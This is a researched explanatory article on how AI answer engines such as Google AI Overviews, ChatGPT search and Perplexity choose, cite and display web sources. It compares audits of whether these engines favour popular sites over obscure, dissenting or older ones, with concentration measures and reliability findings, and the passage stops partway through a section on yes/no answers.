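# What AI answer engines do to obscure, dissenting and older sources

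## How an answer engine chooses its sources

An answer engine retrieves web pages, as a search engine does, but it returns one written answer, usually with citations, instead of a list of pages. The most familiar example is Google's AI Overview, which the company began placing above its ordinary search results in 2024. It appears without the user asking for it. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, also searches the web, and so does Perplexity, whose main product is a cited answer. Researchers often call these systems generative search.

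A ranked list shows readers ten titles and lets them choose one or none to open. An answer engine makes much of that choice beforehand, because its software selects which pages to fetch, use and link to. This selection matters most for little-known, dissenting and old pages, which readers used to reach mainly by scrolling past the famous ones.

### The list that came before

A conventional search engine keeps a stored copy of the web, called an index, and ranks its pages by relevance and signs of authority. The first page of results has about ten unpaid links, called organic results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier user studies that people rarely look past the tenth result and often don't look past the third. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites older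 research in which more than 97% of all clicks fell on the first page.

The first page of ordinary Google results already leaned towards popular sites. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025 and looked up each site in Tranco, a popularity ranking built for academic use. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the organic links and held the top position on 52.7% of queries. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 17% of the sources in ordinary results in spring 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

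The rest of the web is the long tail, the many sites, pages or papers that each receive little attention, while the few at the head receive most of it. A hobbyist's page on lawn moss gets little traffic, but thousands of such pages may hold most of what people have written on minor subjects. A list of links also allows for serendipity, or finding something valuable without looking for it. Someone scanning ten titles about weedkiller may notice one about replacing the grass with clover. It is therefore fair to compare an answer engine with a list that already buried most of the web but still put several pages side by side. Audits disagree on whether AI answers reach further down the tail than that list did.

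### One question, step by step

Google explains its process to website owners with the example of a search for how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model writes several related searches, for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing weeds, and runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. Its ranking systems then fetch pages from the index for each search, and the model uses their text to write an answer with links to supporting pages. Engineers call the general method, searching first and writing from the results, retrieval-augmented generation.

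Google does not publish the sub-queries or the ranked pages behind an individual AI Overview, but OpenAI's API returns both for ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used the API to ask 651 questions about home internet service in the United States 13 times each, finishing on 7 October 2026. For a typical question, ChatGPT wrote about four keyword-style sub-queries, consulted 26 pages and cited three.

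The sub-queries kept 43% of the words in the original question. ChatGPT added the current year to 23% of the sub-queries, which presumably favours recent pages, and added a brand the user had not named to 28%. When Chen and Koudas sent the same question twice on one day, the two sets of sub-queries overlapped by only 2.7% (items in both sets as a share of items in either), and the cited pages overlapped by 15%. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get answers based on mostly different pages.

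ChatGPT's search then merges the sub-query results into one ranked list, and ChatGPT cites pages near the top far more often. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked six to ten and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. All 22,315 cited addresses in the experiment came from the engine's own search results, so a page that the search misses has no chance of being cited. Among pages on the same website, Chen and Koudas found that how often and how high the search retrieved a page explained 32% of the differences in citations, while features of the page itself, such as its length, headings and match to the questions, explained 2.8%. An author who improves a page still depends on whether the engine writes a sub-query that finds it.

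Part of the advantage of a high rank comes from position alone. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. The OpenAI model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini cited it in 57% to 59% regardless of position. Because the tests used small models and commercial questions, the exact numbers may not carry over to the larger models behind the consumer apps.

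ChatGPT's ranked list differs from the familiar search rankings. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% did not appear in Google's top 50 for any of the sub-queries, and 99% did not appear in Bing's top 30. The websites overlapped more than the pages did, since about half of ChatGPT's pages came from sites that appeared in Google's top 50.

Google says its AI features rest on its core ranking systems. Yet Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear among the first-page results for the same query, and Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% were absent even from the top 100. Fan-out could explain the difference, because a page may rank high for a sub-query such as "remove weeds without chemicals" and nowhere for the question the person typed. Chen and Koudas could check that explanation for Gemini, which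 searches through Google and reports its sub-queries. Only 5.6% of the pages it cited were in Google's top ten for those sub-queries, and 93% were outside the top 50. Fan-out cannot account for a gap that large. But Gemini's interface and AI Overviews are separate products, and outsiders cannot run the same check on AI Overviews.

In the last step, the engine attaches links to its text, but a linked page may not support the sentence that cites it. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For another 7.0%, the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the claim.

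### Retrieved, cited and shown

An engine may retrieve a page without citing it, or cite a page without showing it to the reader. In studies, "sources" can refer to pages retrieved, cited or shown, and these counts differ widely.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between the pages a model visits and those it cites, using about 14,000 answers that people received from search-equipped models in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models visited four and gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to have no gap, with a median of two pages visited and two cited, but Strauss and colleagues doubt the logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its own record of visits, which suggests that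 OpenAI trimmed the record before releasing it. Chen and Koudas (2026) saw 26 pages per question, which makes that suspicion more plausible, though they tested a newer model.

The screen layout also limits which sources readers see at first. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025, an AI Overview on a desktop computer highlighted up to three sources beside the text and put the others behind a "Show all" button. A phone might display no sources until the reader tapped "Show more". Grossman and colleagues found the same limit of three in December 2025 and counted an average of 9.24 sources per AI Overview, so about two thirds of the citations were behind a button. The display may have changed since. In summer 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected an average of 16.7 different sites per English-language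 AI Overview without opening any extra panel, as they report in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*.

If an answer engine cites an obscure site ninth, the citation counts in full towards a tally of citations, but almost nobody sees it on a layout that shows three sources.

### Answers with no source at all

A language model can also answer from patterns it learned in training, in which case no page receives credit. In the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, models skipped the search in 15.6% of answers even in search mode. The share was 34% for Gemini and 24% for GPT-4o.

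Skipping the search is sometimes sensible. Kirsten and colleagues asked five engines for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, never did and got every answer right. Google's AI Overview cited nearly six pages per question and made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. But skipping the search failed on recent events. When asked about the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, who died in September 2025, GPT-4o lacked current information and said he was alive.

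The model's memory also influences answers that involve a search. Chen and Koudas first asked ChatGPT's model, with search switched off, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When the model named a brand, ChatGPT later included it in its sub-queries for that question in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. Websites the model named had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other websites at the same rank. No cited page supported 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user had not raised.

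All of this favours the well known. Chen and Koudas repeated the study with small vendors of software for architecture and engineering firms. Answering from memory, ChatGPT's model named the vendors they tracked in response to 2% to 16% of the questions, compared with 61% to 72% for the large internet providers. A small vendor depended on the search finding its pages, or someone else's page that named it.

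### Measuring concentration

To judge whether an engine spreads its citations or piles them up, researchers borrow measures that economists use for incomes and markets. Let cᵢ be the number of citations that domain i receives and C the total for all n domains. The share of domain i is then

sᵢ = cᵢ / C

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the largest sᵢ. The Gini coefficient compares every domain with every other and adds up the differences:

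G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2 · n · C)

It equals 0 when all domains have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single domain among very many has nearly all of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. The index also has a plain meaning: it is the probability that two citations drawn at random (putting the first one back before drawing the second) point to the same domain. If N domains have equal shares of 1/N, the index comes to N × (1/N)² = 1/N. Turning that around gives the effective number, which is the number of equally cited sources that would produce the concentration observed:

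effective number = 1 / HHI

Suppose two engines each produce 100 citations. Engine A cites ten domains ten times each. Engine B cites one domain 50 times and fifty other domains once each.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Domains cited | 10 | 51 |
| Top share | 10% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.48 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 | 0.50² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255 |
| Effective number | 10 | 3.9 |

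Engine B cites five times as many sites, but its citations are more concentrated on every measure. An engine that cites more domains may therefore still take half of its citations from one site.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the cited domains but does not reflect how few there are. An engine that cited only two domains, 50 times each, would score 0, the same as Engine A, although its index would be 0.5 and its effective number 2. The effective number barely reflects the long tail of rarely cited domains. If Engine B spread its other 50% over five thousand domains instead of fifty, its effective number would rise only from 3.9 to 4.0. Studying how engines treat obscure sites therefore also requires a count of the small domains they cite.

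Measured concentration also depends on what counts as one source. Li and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.895 for the AI answers that Baidu, the Chinese search engine, gave to Chinese queries, against 0.462 for Google's answers in English. One Baidu address accounted for 27.1% of all references. They counted Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform as separate sources, so grouping them by owner would raise the top share further.

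These numbers also vary because the engines cite different pages from one run to the next. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeatedly submitted sets of 200 queries to three engines. Citations followed a power law, with a few domains receiving a great many and most receiving one or two. In one sample about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World had 6.0%, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped (5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%), so a single sample cannot establish which site is cited more often.

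### How often people see an AI answer

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, so any change had to come from Google. In the United States, the share that produced an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. The best recent estimate for all U.S. Google searches is lower, at about 40% by mid-2026 (Liu, 2026, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*). Liu cites the web-traffic firm Similarweb, which measured 43%, up from 15% a year earlier. Measurements of the share of searches with AI Overviews since 2024 range from 14% to 97%.

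| Period | Searches counted | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12,000 test queries, US results | 42% | Aral and colleagues |
| March 2025 | 68,879 searches by a panel of 900 US adults | 18% | Pew Research Center |
| 2025 | The same 12,000 test queries, US results | 67% | Aral and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 5,000 sampled real queries | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
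| March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending queries | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| June–July 2026 | 499 English queries, run from Milan | 97.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | All US searches (estimate) | About 40% | Liu |

Most of the variation in how often studies find AI Overviews comes from the kinds of searches they include. A test set gives each query equal weight and tends to contain questions, while a panel records what people really type, including the names of shops or websites they already intend to visit. Pew Research Center found an AI Overview on 8% of searches of one or two words and on 53% of searches of ten words or more. Xu and colleagues found one on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Grossman and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of phrasing, by reducing each of 1,000 questions to keywords on the same subject. The questions produced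 an AI Overview 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%. Phrasing therefore matters by itself, but much of the difference between questions and other searches must come from their subjects.

Google also holds back AI Overviews on some topics. Its *AI features and your website* says they are designed to appear where they add benefit, but Google publishes no list of criteria. They appear less often for news. Grossman and colleagues saw them on 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the previous five days and on 12.7% of older ones. This accounts for much of the low figure from Xu and colleagues, who used only trending queries. The 97% from Li and colleagues is high because about two thirds of their queries were for general knowledge.

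Aral and colleagues found growth on identical queries, so the increase is clearly not just a change in the mix of searches. Similarweb's 15% for mid-2025 is close to Pew's 18% from that spring, which makes the later 43% figure somewhat more credible.

In 2025, searches for a brand or a website were the least likely to bring up an AI Overview, at 15% in the seven countries that Aral and colleagues could compare across years. That figure may be out of date. DemandSphere, which sells search-tracking data, reports its daily tracking of brand-name searches in *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026). The share with an AI Overview held near 27% for most of September 2026, jumped to 90.5% on 27 September and stayed above 80% afterwards.

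## Obscure websites: three audits that disagree

Answer engines could help obscure websites by citing sites that people would not have scrolled to, or hurt them by drawing most answers from the same few hundred famous sites. Three large audits tested this by running thousands of searches, collecting the links in the AI answers and in the ordinary results, and looking up how popular each linked site was. One found that AI answers link to fewer little-visited sites than ordinary results do, and the other two found that they link to more.

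### The audits

Aral and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have the most data, with 2.8 million results. About nine in ten of their queries are questions or phrases that people once typed into Google, Bing or Quora, all of them in English. They used a commercial service that fetches the results Google would show in a given country, and covered seven countries in autumn 2024 and 243 countries and territories between late August and mid-November 2025.

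They measured popularity with Cisco's list of the million domains that computers on its network look up most often. For each search that produced both an AI Overview and ordinary results, they calculated the share of each set's links that went to the top 1,000 domains, to the rest of the million, and to domains not on the list. On average, AI Overviews linked significantly more to the top 1,000 and significantly less to everything below it.

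Grossman and colleagues found the reverse in their December 2025 audit. They ran 11,500 queries through Google, imitating a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models behind Google's chatbot. Just over 40% of the queries were a sample of real searches. The rest included product searches, debate questions, "near me" searches and requests for simple explanations taken from Reddit. The comparison uses only the 7,439 queries for which ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources. They used the Tranco ranking to measure websites' popularity.

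| Links to the 1,000 most popular sites | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Share of first-ranked sources | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

AI Overviews differ from ordinary results by only 1.3 percentage points across all sources, but by 12.7 points for sources in first place. When Grossman and colleagues grouped sites by rank, both AI systems differed most from ordinary search on sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which get plenty of traffic but aren't widely known.

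Gemini's gap is larger partly because many popular sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block Google from using their pages in Gemini's answers. But Gemini and AI Overviews were still less likely than ordinary search to cite popular sites in a regression that controlled for blocking and type of site.

Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries through ordinary Google search and five AI engines in September 2025, from the United States and again from Germany. The engines were AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that always searches the web and one that can skip the search. The queries came from Bing, chatbot logs and lists of political, scientific, shopping and trending topics. Tranco's million most popular sites made up 89% of the domains in ordinary results and 81% to 86% in the AI engines, with AI Overviews at 85%. The top 1,000 sites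 made up 38% of the domains in ordinary results and 34% in AI Overviews.

The GPT-4o version that could skip the search had the largest share of domains outside the top million, at 19%. But among its domains inside the top million, the median rank was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary results and 5,647 for Sonar. It seems to have cited more highly ranked sites and more unranked ones, with fewer in between. These figures rest on few citations, because this version rarely searched except on shopping and government regulation, and it gave about one link for every four answers.

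### Why the results might differ

The audits may disagree because they used different popularity lists. Both audits that found a shift towards less popular sites used Tranco, and the one that found the opposite used Cisco's list. Cisco counts the requests that computers send to turn a domain name into a network address, so its list also reflects background traffic from apps and devices. Tranco combines several rankings, including Cisco's. About 21% of the domains in Aral and colleagues' ordinary results were missing from Cisco's list of a million domains, while 11% of those in Kirsten and colleagues' were missing from Tranco's. But a list that leaves out many small sites does so for both AI answers and ordinary results. To reverse the finding, it would have to misplace the particular sites that AI Overviews cite more often than ordinary search does. Nobody has tested both lists on the same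 set of links.

The audits' dates explain little of their disagreement. The MIT group ran the second of its three rounds between 28 August and 5 September 2025, at almost the same time as Kirsten and colleagues ran theirs. The MIT group's 2024 round makes up less than 3% of its searches.

Location is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Grossman and colleagues tested only American locations, while the MIT audit covered 243 countries and territories in 2025, including the United States, and counted each search in each country equally. If someone in Indonesia types a question in English, the ordinary results may include Indonesian sites, while the AI Overview may cite the same international sites that an American would see. That would make AI Overviews look more concentrated than ordinary results worldwide, even if they were less concentrated in the United States. Kirsten and colleagues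 found no systematic difference between the United States and Germany, but one rich European country is a weak test.

The method of averaging could matter too. The supplement to the MIT paper reports that 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's list, against 21.2% of those in ordinary results. This fits poorly with the paper's main finding that AI Overviews cited fewer unlisted sites. The two findings can both be true if one comes from pooling all the links and the other from averaging over searches. Suppose one AI Overview cites two famous sites, and another cites eighteen sites, nine of them unlisted. Pooling the links gives nine unlisted sites out of twenty, or 45%. Averaging the two shares, 0% and 50%, gives 25%.

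Whether a study averages by search or pools all the links would matter far more for AI Overviews than for ordinary results, which nearly always have about ten links. Kirsten and colleagues found that 15% of AI Overviews cited two pages or fewer, usually in reply to short factual questions such as a university's motto, while about 2% of queries brought up more than thirty pages. Many of the short answers presumably cite famous reference sites. Averaging by search gives them as much weight as the long answers, which would push the AI figure towards popular sites. Grossman and colleagues pooled the links instead.

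Counting distinct domains instead of links doesn't settle the disagreement either. In Grossman and colleagues' data, ordinary search had the most distinct domains within the top 10,000, and Gemini had the most outside it. AI Overviews had more than ordinary search only beyond rank 100,000.

Counting only the most visible sources makes the disagreement harder to explain. Aral and colleagues counted every reference in an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues did too, but when they counted only the first source or the first three, the gap in favour of less popular sites grew within the top 1,000. If Aral and colleagues counted too many sources that readers never see, correcting for that would probably weaken their result.

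It would help to rank one set of links on both lists, separate the American searches in the MIT data, and pool the MIT links instead of averaging by search. None of these checks needs new searches. Until someone does them, the evidence for the United States on balance suggests a small shift towards less popular sites in AI Overviews and a larger one in Gemini. Of the three audits, only MIT's has data for most other countries, and it suggests a shift towards more popular sites.

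### A concentrated head and a long tail

AI answers can draw heavily on a few sites and still cite thousands of obscure ones. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web pages that ordinary users see. The answers cited 7,675 domains. Of these, 59.1% were cited once, and another 16.5% twice. The top 25 domains received 23.8% of all citations, and Wikipedia alone received about 3.6%.

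The Gini coefficient was 0.68 for the four engines together, higher than for any one of them (0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT). This is probably because the engines have many of their most-cited domains in common, but few of the domains they cite only once. The four engines' domain counts add up to 11,369, so more than half of the 7,675 distinct domains must have appeared in only one engine.

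Ordinary search also has a long tail of sites that rarely appear. Xu and colleagues compared the sites cited in AI Overviews with those linked elsewhere on the first page for trending queries in March and April 2026. Over 40 days, 56.2% of the sites in AI Overviews were cited only once, and 52.5% of the sites on the rest of the page were linked only once. The difference was larger among the most common sites, with the top five supplying 20.0% of AI citations and 47.0% of the other links. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the page, about 32 per search, and half of those links went to social media, forums and video platforms. They were therefore mainly comparing AI Overviews with a page crowded with Facebook, Instagram and YouTube links, rather than with ten organic results.

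In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 older Google questions, 1,000 on each of eleven topics, through Google and two other AI systems: OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model with web search, and Perplexity's search service feeding a Grok model from xAI. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | GPT-4o-mini with search |
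|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with Wikipedia among the sources | 81% | 28% | 58% | 49% |
| Average citations per query | 9.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Distinct domains | 26,891 | 14,279 | 22,562 | 7,606 |
| Distinct domains per 100 citations | 26 | 32 | 36 | 22 |

Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system. Its figure for AI Overviews looks low because only 57.8% of the queries produced an overview, so Wikipedia probably appeared in about half of the overviews Google did show. Ordinary search reached the most domains in total because it returns more links and nearly always returns them. AI Overviews and Perplexity with Grok cited more distinct domains per citation, partly because they gave fewer links and new domains turn up less often as the number of links grows. The OpenAI model gave the fewest citations, which should have raised its ratio, but it still had the lowest variety per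 citation.

A site can look dominant or marginal depending on whether a study measures the share of answers that cite it or its share of all citations. Wikipedia appeared for 28% of queries in the AI Overviews that Huang and colleagues studied, but made up 4.4% of citations in those that Xu and colleagues studied. Marketing firms publish conflicting headline figures because they differ in which share they measure and in the queries and month they choose.

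Domain popularity is also an imperfect measure of obscurity. A Reddit post by an unknown gardener counts as a link to one of the most popular sites, while a product page from a small fertiliser company counts as a link to a little-visited one. AI answers use forum posts much less than ordinary search results do. Reddit appeared for 42% of queries in Huang and colleagues' ordinary results and for 7% in AI Overviews, and Quora fell from 24% to 8%. Social media and forums supplied 0.1% of the OpenAI model's citations. Kirsten and colleagues found that the GPT-4o engines relied heavily on company sites and encyclopedias and little on forums. An engine that replaced forum posts with company pages would score better on citing little-visited sites, but it would also leave out many little-known writers.

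### Sites that belong to the engine's owner

In Grossman and colleagues' audit, most of the large sites whose citations changed significantly were cited less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. The main exceptions were google.com and youtube.com, both owned by Google, which were cited more often. Gemini also cited YouTube more often than ordinary search did, though by a smaller margin.

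This fits Google favouring its own sites, but other engines cite them heavily too. Perplexity with Grok included YouTube among its sources for 38% of Huang and colleagues' queries, and neither Perplexity nor xAI has any stake in YouTube. OpenAI's model cited google.com for 25% of travel questions, probably for maps and travel listings. Video sites made up 8.7% of the domains that Perplexity with Grok cited and 3.7% of those in AI Overviews. So some of the gain may come from content that is useful for answering questions on any engine, such as a video with a transcript that explains a task step by step. Google's AI also gives Google's sites more room than its ordinary ranking does for the same questions, which is better evidence of favouritism. An outsider can't tell from the links alone whether Google intended that.

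The Chinese search engine Baidu is a stronger example. The audit of Baidu and Google described earlier found that a single Baidu address received more than a quarter of all references in Baidu's AI answers. The same question arises for Doubao, a Chinese assistant, because its owner, ByteDance, also runs the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. A company that owns both an engine and its possible sources has the opportunity to favour itself, but that alone is not evidence that it does.

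### Different engines, different sources

Researchers call the overlap measure described earlier (items in both sets as a share of items in either) Jaccard similarity. Two lists of nine pages that share three pages contain fifteen different pages, so their similarity is 3/15, or 0.2. Grossman and colleagues compared three Google products on the same questions. The average similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Overlap was lowest on product searches, at 0.06 to 0.08, and highest on debate questions, where AI Overviews and ordinary results reached 0.24.

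Google's ordinary results differ from Bing's even more than they differ from AI Overviews, so large differences between search results are not unique to AI. Grossman and colleagues measured this with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists and gives more weight to the top of each list. Google and Bing scored 0.14 on 100 queries, while AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 on the full set of queries. But AI Overviews reach more people than Bing does. Grossman and colleagues estimate that if AI Overviews appeared on half of Google's searches, they would answer more than eleven times as many queries a day as Bing.

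Engines overlap more in the sites they cite most overall than in the pages they cite for a particular question. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 domains that each system cited most across all 11,000 questions. AI Overviews and ordinary search results shared about 81 of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.68. OpenAI's model shared only about 40 of its top 100 with either, and Perplexity and Grok shared 52 to 55. Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubbles" for this situation, in which people who ask different engines the same question see different sources and have no easy way to notice.

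Because of this variety, one engine may cite an obscure site that another leaves out. But people who use only one engine don't benefit from the sites that others cite.

Sources also change when the engine and the question stay the same. Grossman and colleagues sent each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, from the same place and type of device. The similarity between the two sets of results was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Switching from a phone to a desktop lowered the AI Overviews figure to 0.55, while changing the city hardly mattered.

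Trivial changes in wording had a larger effect. The sources AI Overviews gave for two identical queries had a rank-biased overlap of 0.69, but edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark lowered it to 0.49. The overlap for ordinary search fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's overlap hardly changed, but its sources already varied so much that an edit could add little variation. Users who sign in to Google may see somewhat steadier sources, judging by a small test with one author's account.

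Turnover is greater over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, AI Overviews kept 18% of their links, while ordinary results kept 45%. For the two GPT-4o engines, the average popularity rank of the sites also shifted by as much as 40,000 places on some sets of queries, although a few very obscure sites can change an average rank substantially.

This turnover matters for the dispute between the audits because a one-off measurement could fall in an unusual month for an engine. An engine may also cite a small site to one reader but not the next, for no reason the site's owner could discover. Over many searches, though, the turnover should spread citations across more sites than any single run shows.

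### Whether the lesser-known sites are reliable

More links to obscure sites would have a downside if those sites were unreliable, and the audits disagree about reliability too. Aral and colleagues looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that rates news and information sites. They found that AI Overviews linked significantly less to high-credibility sites and more to low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. AI Overviews also linked less to left-leaning sites and more to right-leaning and centrist ones. But the "low" group includes sites the database rates as medium, and the database had ratings for only about a fifth of the domains.

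Xu and colleagues scored sites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and the other links on the first page averaged 0.61. The gap came from lower-scoring links further down the page. The first ordinary link alone scored 0.78, against 0.74 for AI Overviews in that comparison. The first three links also scored slightly higher than AI Overviews, and the first five scored almost the same. A person who reads only the top result would probably do no better with the AI's sources, but someone who clicks on links further down might.

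Xu and colleagues may well disagree with the MIT audit because they used trending queries and counted every link on the page, including social media. The ratings don't explain the disagreement, because AI Overviews still scored better when Xu and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual accuracy.

Grossman and colleagues studied one sensitive subject and got a result closer to the MIT audit's. They asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Among the sources that had a credibility rating, about half of the total, sites with low or medium credibility made up 10.6% in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Gemini cited the fan-encyclopedia host Fandom and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, more often than ordinary search did, and both AI systems cited congress.gov less.

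The organisations that rate sites concentrate on those with an audience, so we can learn little about truly obscure sites from these ratings. A local historian's website has no score and is left out of every comparison. The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the sources in AI Overviews that appeared nowhere on the first page of results. Those with a score averaged 0.76, slightly above the 0.72 for sources that did appear there, and only 3.4% of them were social media or forum pages, compared with 18.5%. Grossman and colleagues found that the AI systems were no more likely than ordinary search to cite sites with security threats, although Gemini more often cited sites that American schools and libraries must block for children. Less reassuringly, they also found fewer government and university sites in AI answers, and nearly all the AI-written pages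 that Allaham and Diakopoulos detected lay outside the 25 most cited domains.

A single weak source can spoil an answer. In December 2025, before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua had fought, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim. Facebook is among the most popular sites in the world, so a rule that preferred popular sites would not have helped.

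Grossman and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI companies draw more on popular and reputable sources. They point to the Russian search engine Yandex, which appears to write its summaries from the top five ordinary results. That approach would reduce the risk from unvetted sites by excluding nearly all of them. They also suggest that search companies pay for independent ratings of niche sites, which would keep the variety and directly address the lack of information. The ratings would be expensive, and somebody would have to decide which of millions of small sites to rate first.

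### Use without credit, and credit without use

The audits of AI Overviews could count only the pages that Google cited, so they missed any uncited pages that influenced the answers. The experiment on home internet service showed that ChatGPT cites only a small part of the pages it consults. If Google's uncited pages are mostly from small sites, the audits understate how much its answers depend on those sites, but if they are mostly from famous sites, the answers are less diverse than the audits suggest. No published audit shows which is true for Google.

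Some answers cite no sources. In the MIT audit, AI Overviews showed references in 92% of answers on most subjects but in 50% of answers about Covid. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample of four engines, 8.8% of answers had no citation, rising to 11.6% for health questions.

In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in China. They sent 614 queries, three times each, to the websites and mobile apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen, and collected about 161,000 citations. About 13% of the brand mentions in the answers matched none of the cited pages. Those mentions could have come from the model's memory or from pages that the engine read but did not list.

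They also found the opposite problem. More than half of the citations were nominal, meaning that the answer made little identifiable use of the page it listed. Only 8.3% of the brands on the cited pages appeared in the answers. The researchers work for the research institute of Aidso, which has an AI search monitoring tool, and they used a language model to judge how much of each page an answer used, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.

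Huang and colleagues measured the same thing differently. They split 1,100 answers from each system into single statements and downloaded the pages that each answer cited. A language model then estimated the probability that each page contained a passage supporting each statement. In AI Overviews, the estimate for Wikipedia pages was on average 5.4 percentage points above the average for all sources of the same answer, while the estimate for social media and forum pages was 22.1 points below it. AI Overviews may therefore list a Reddit thread while taking most of their content from an encyclopedia. For Perplexity with Grok, Wikipedia's advantage was 9.6 points.

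Small sites often have short pages, but page length may matter much less to a page's influence on the answer than it first seemed to. In AI Overviews, pages of fewer than 200 words scored 17.7 points below the average for their answers. That score used each page's best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages that might match a statement. When Huang and colleagues instead averaged all passages on a smaller sample, the shortfall shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

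## Dissenting views: ten results become one answer

An answer drawn from many sources may still present only one view. For *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked Perplexity in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated. Some of the documents it retrieved supported a plain yes, and others described exceptions, such as people allergic to the vaccine. Perplexity answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone and left out the exceptions. The titles and snippets on a page of search results might have shown the reader that the sources differed.

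Such conflicts are common. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 25% of unambiguous questions brought up contradictory evidence.

### Yes, no or mixed

Kirsten and colleagues measured how often AI answers take a side. They collected 209 yes-or-no questions from people's conversations with a chatbot, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs nowadays to have full Korean titles. To avoid questions with an obvious answer, they had a language model estimate the probability of a "yes" and kept only questions between 40% and 60%. Another model then labelled each answer affirmative, negative or mixed, where "mixed" meant that the answer went both ways or took no position.

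Across the five AI engines, 55% of answers were affirmative, 19% were negative and 26% were mixed, so about three quarters took a side. The researchers labelled each of the top ten ordinary Google results by its title and snippet. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions.

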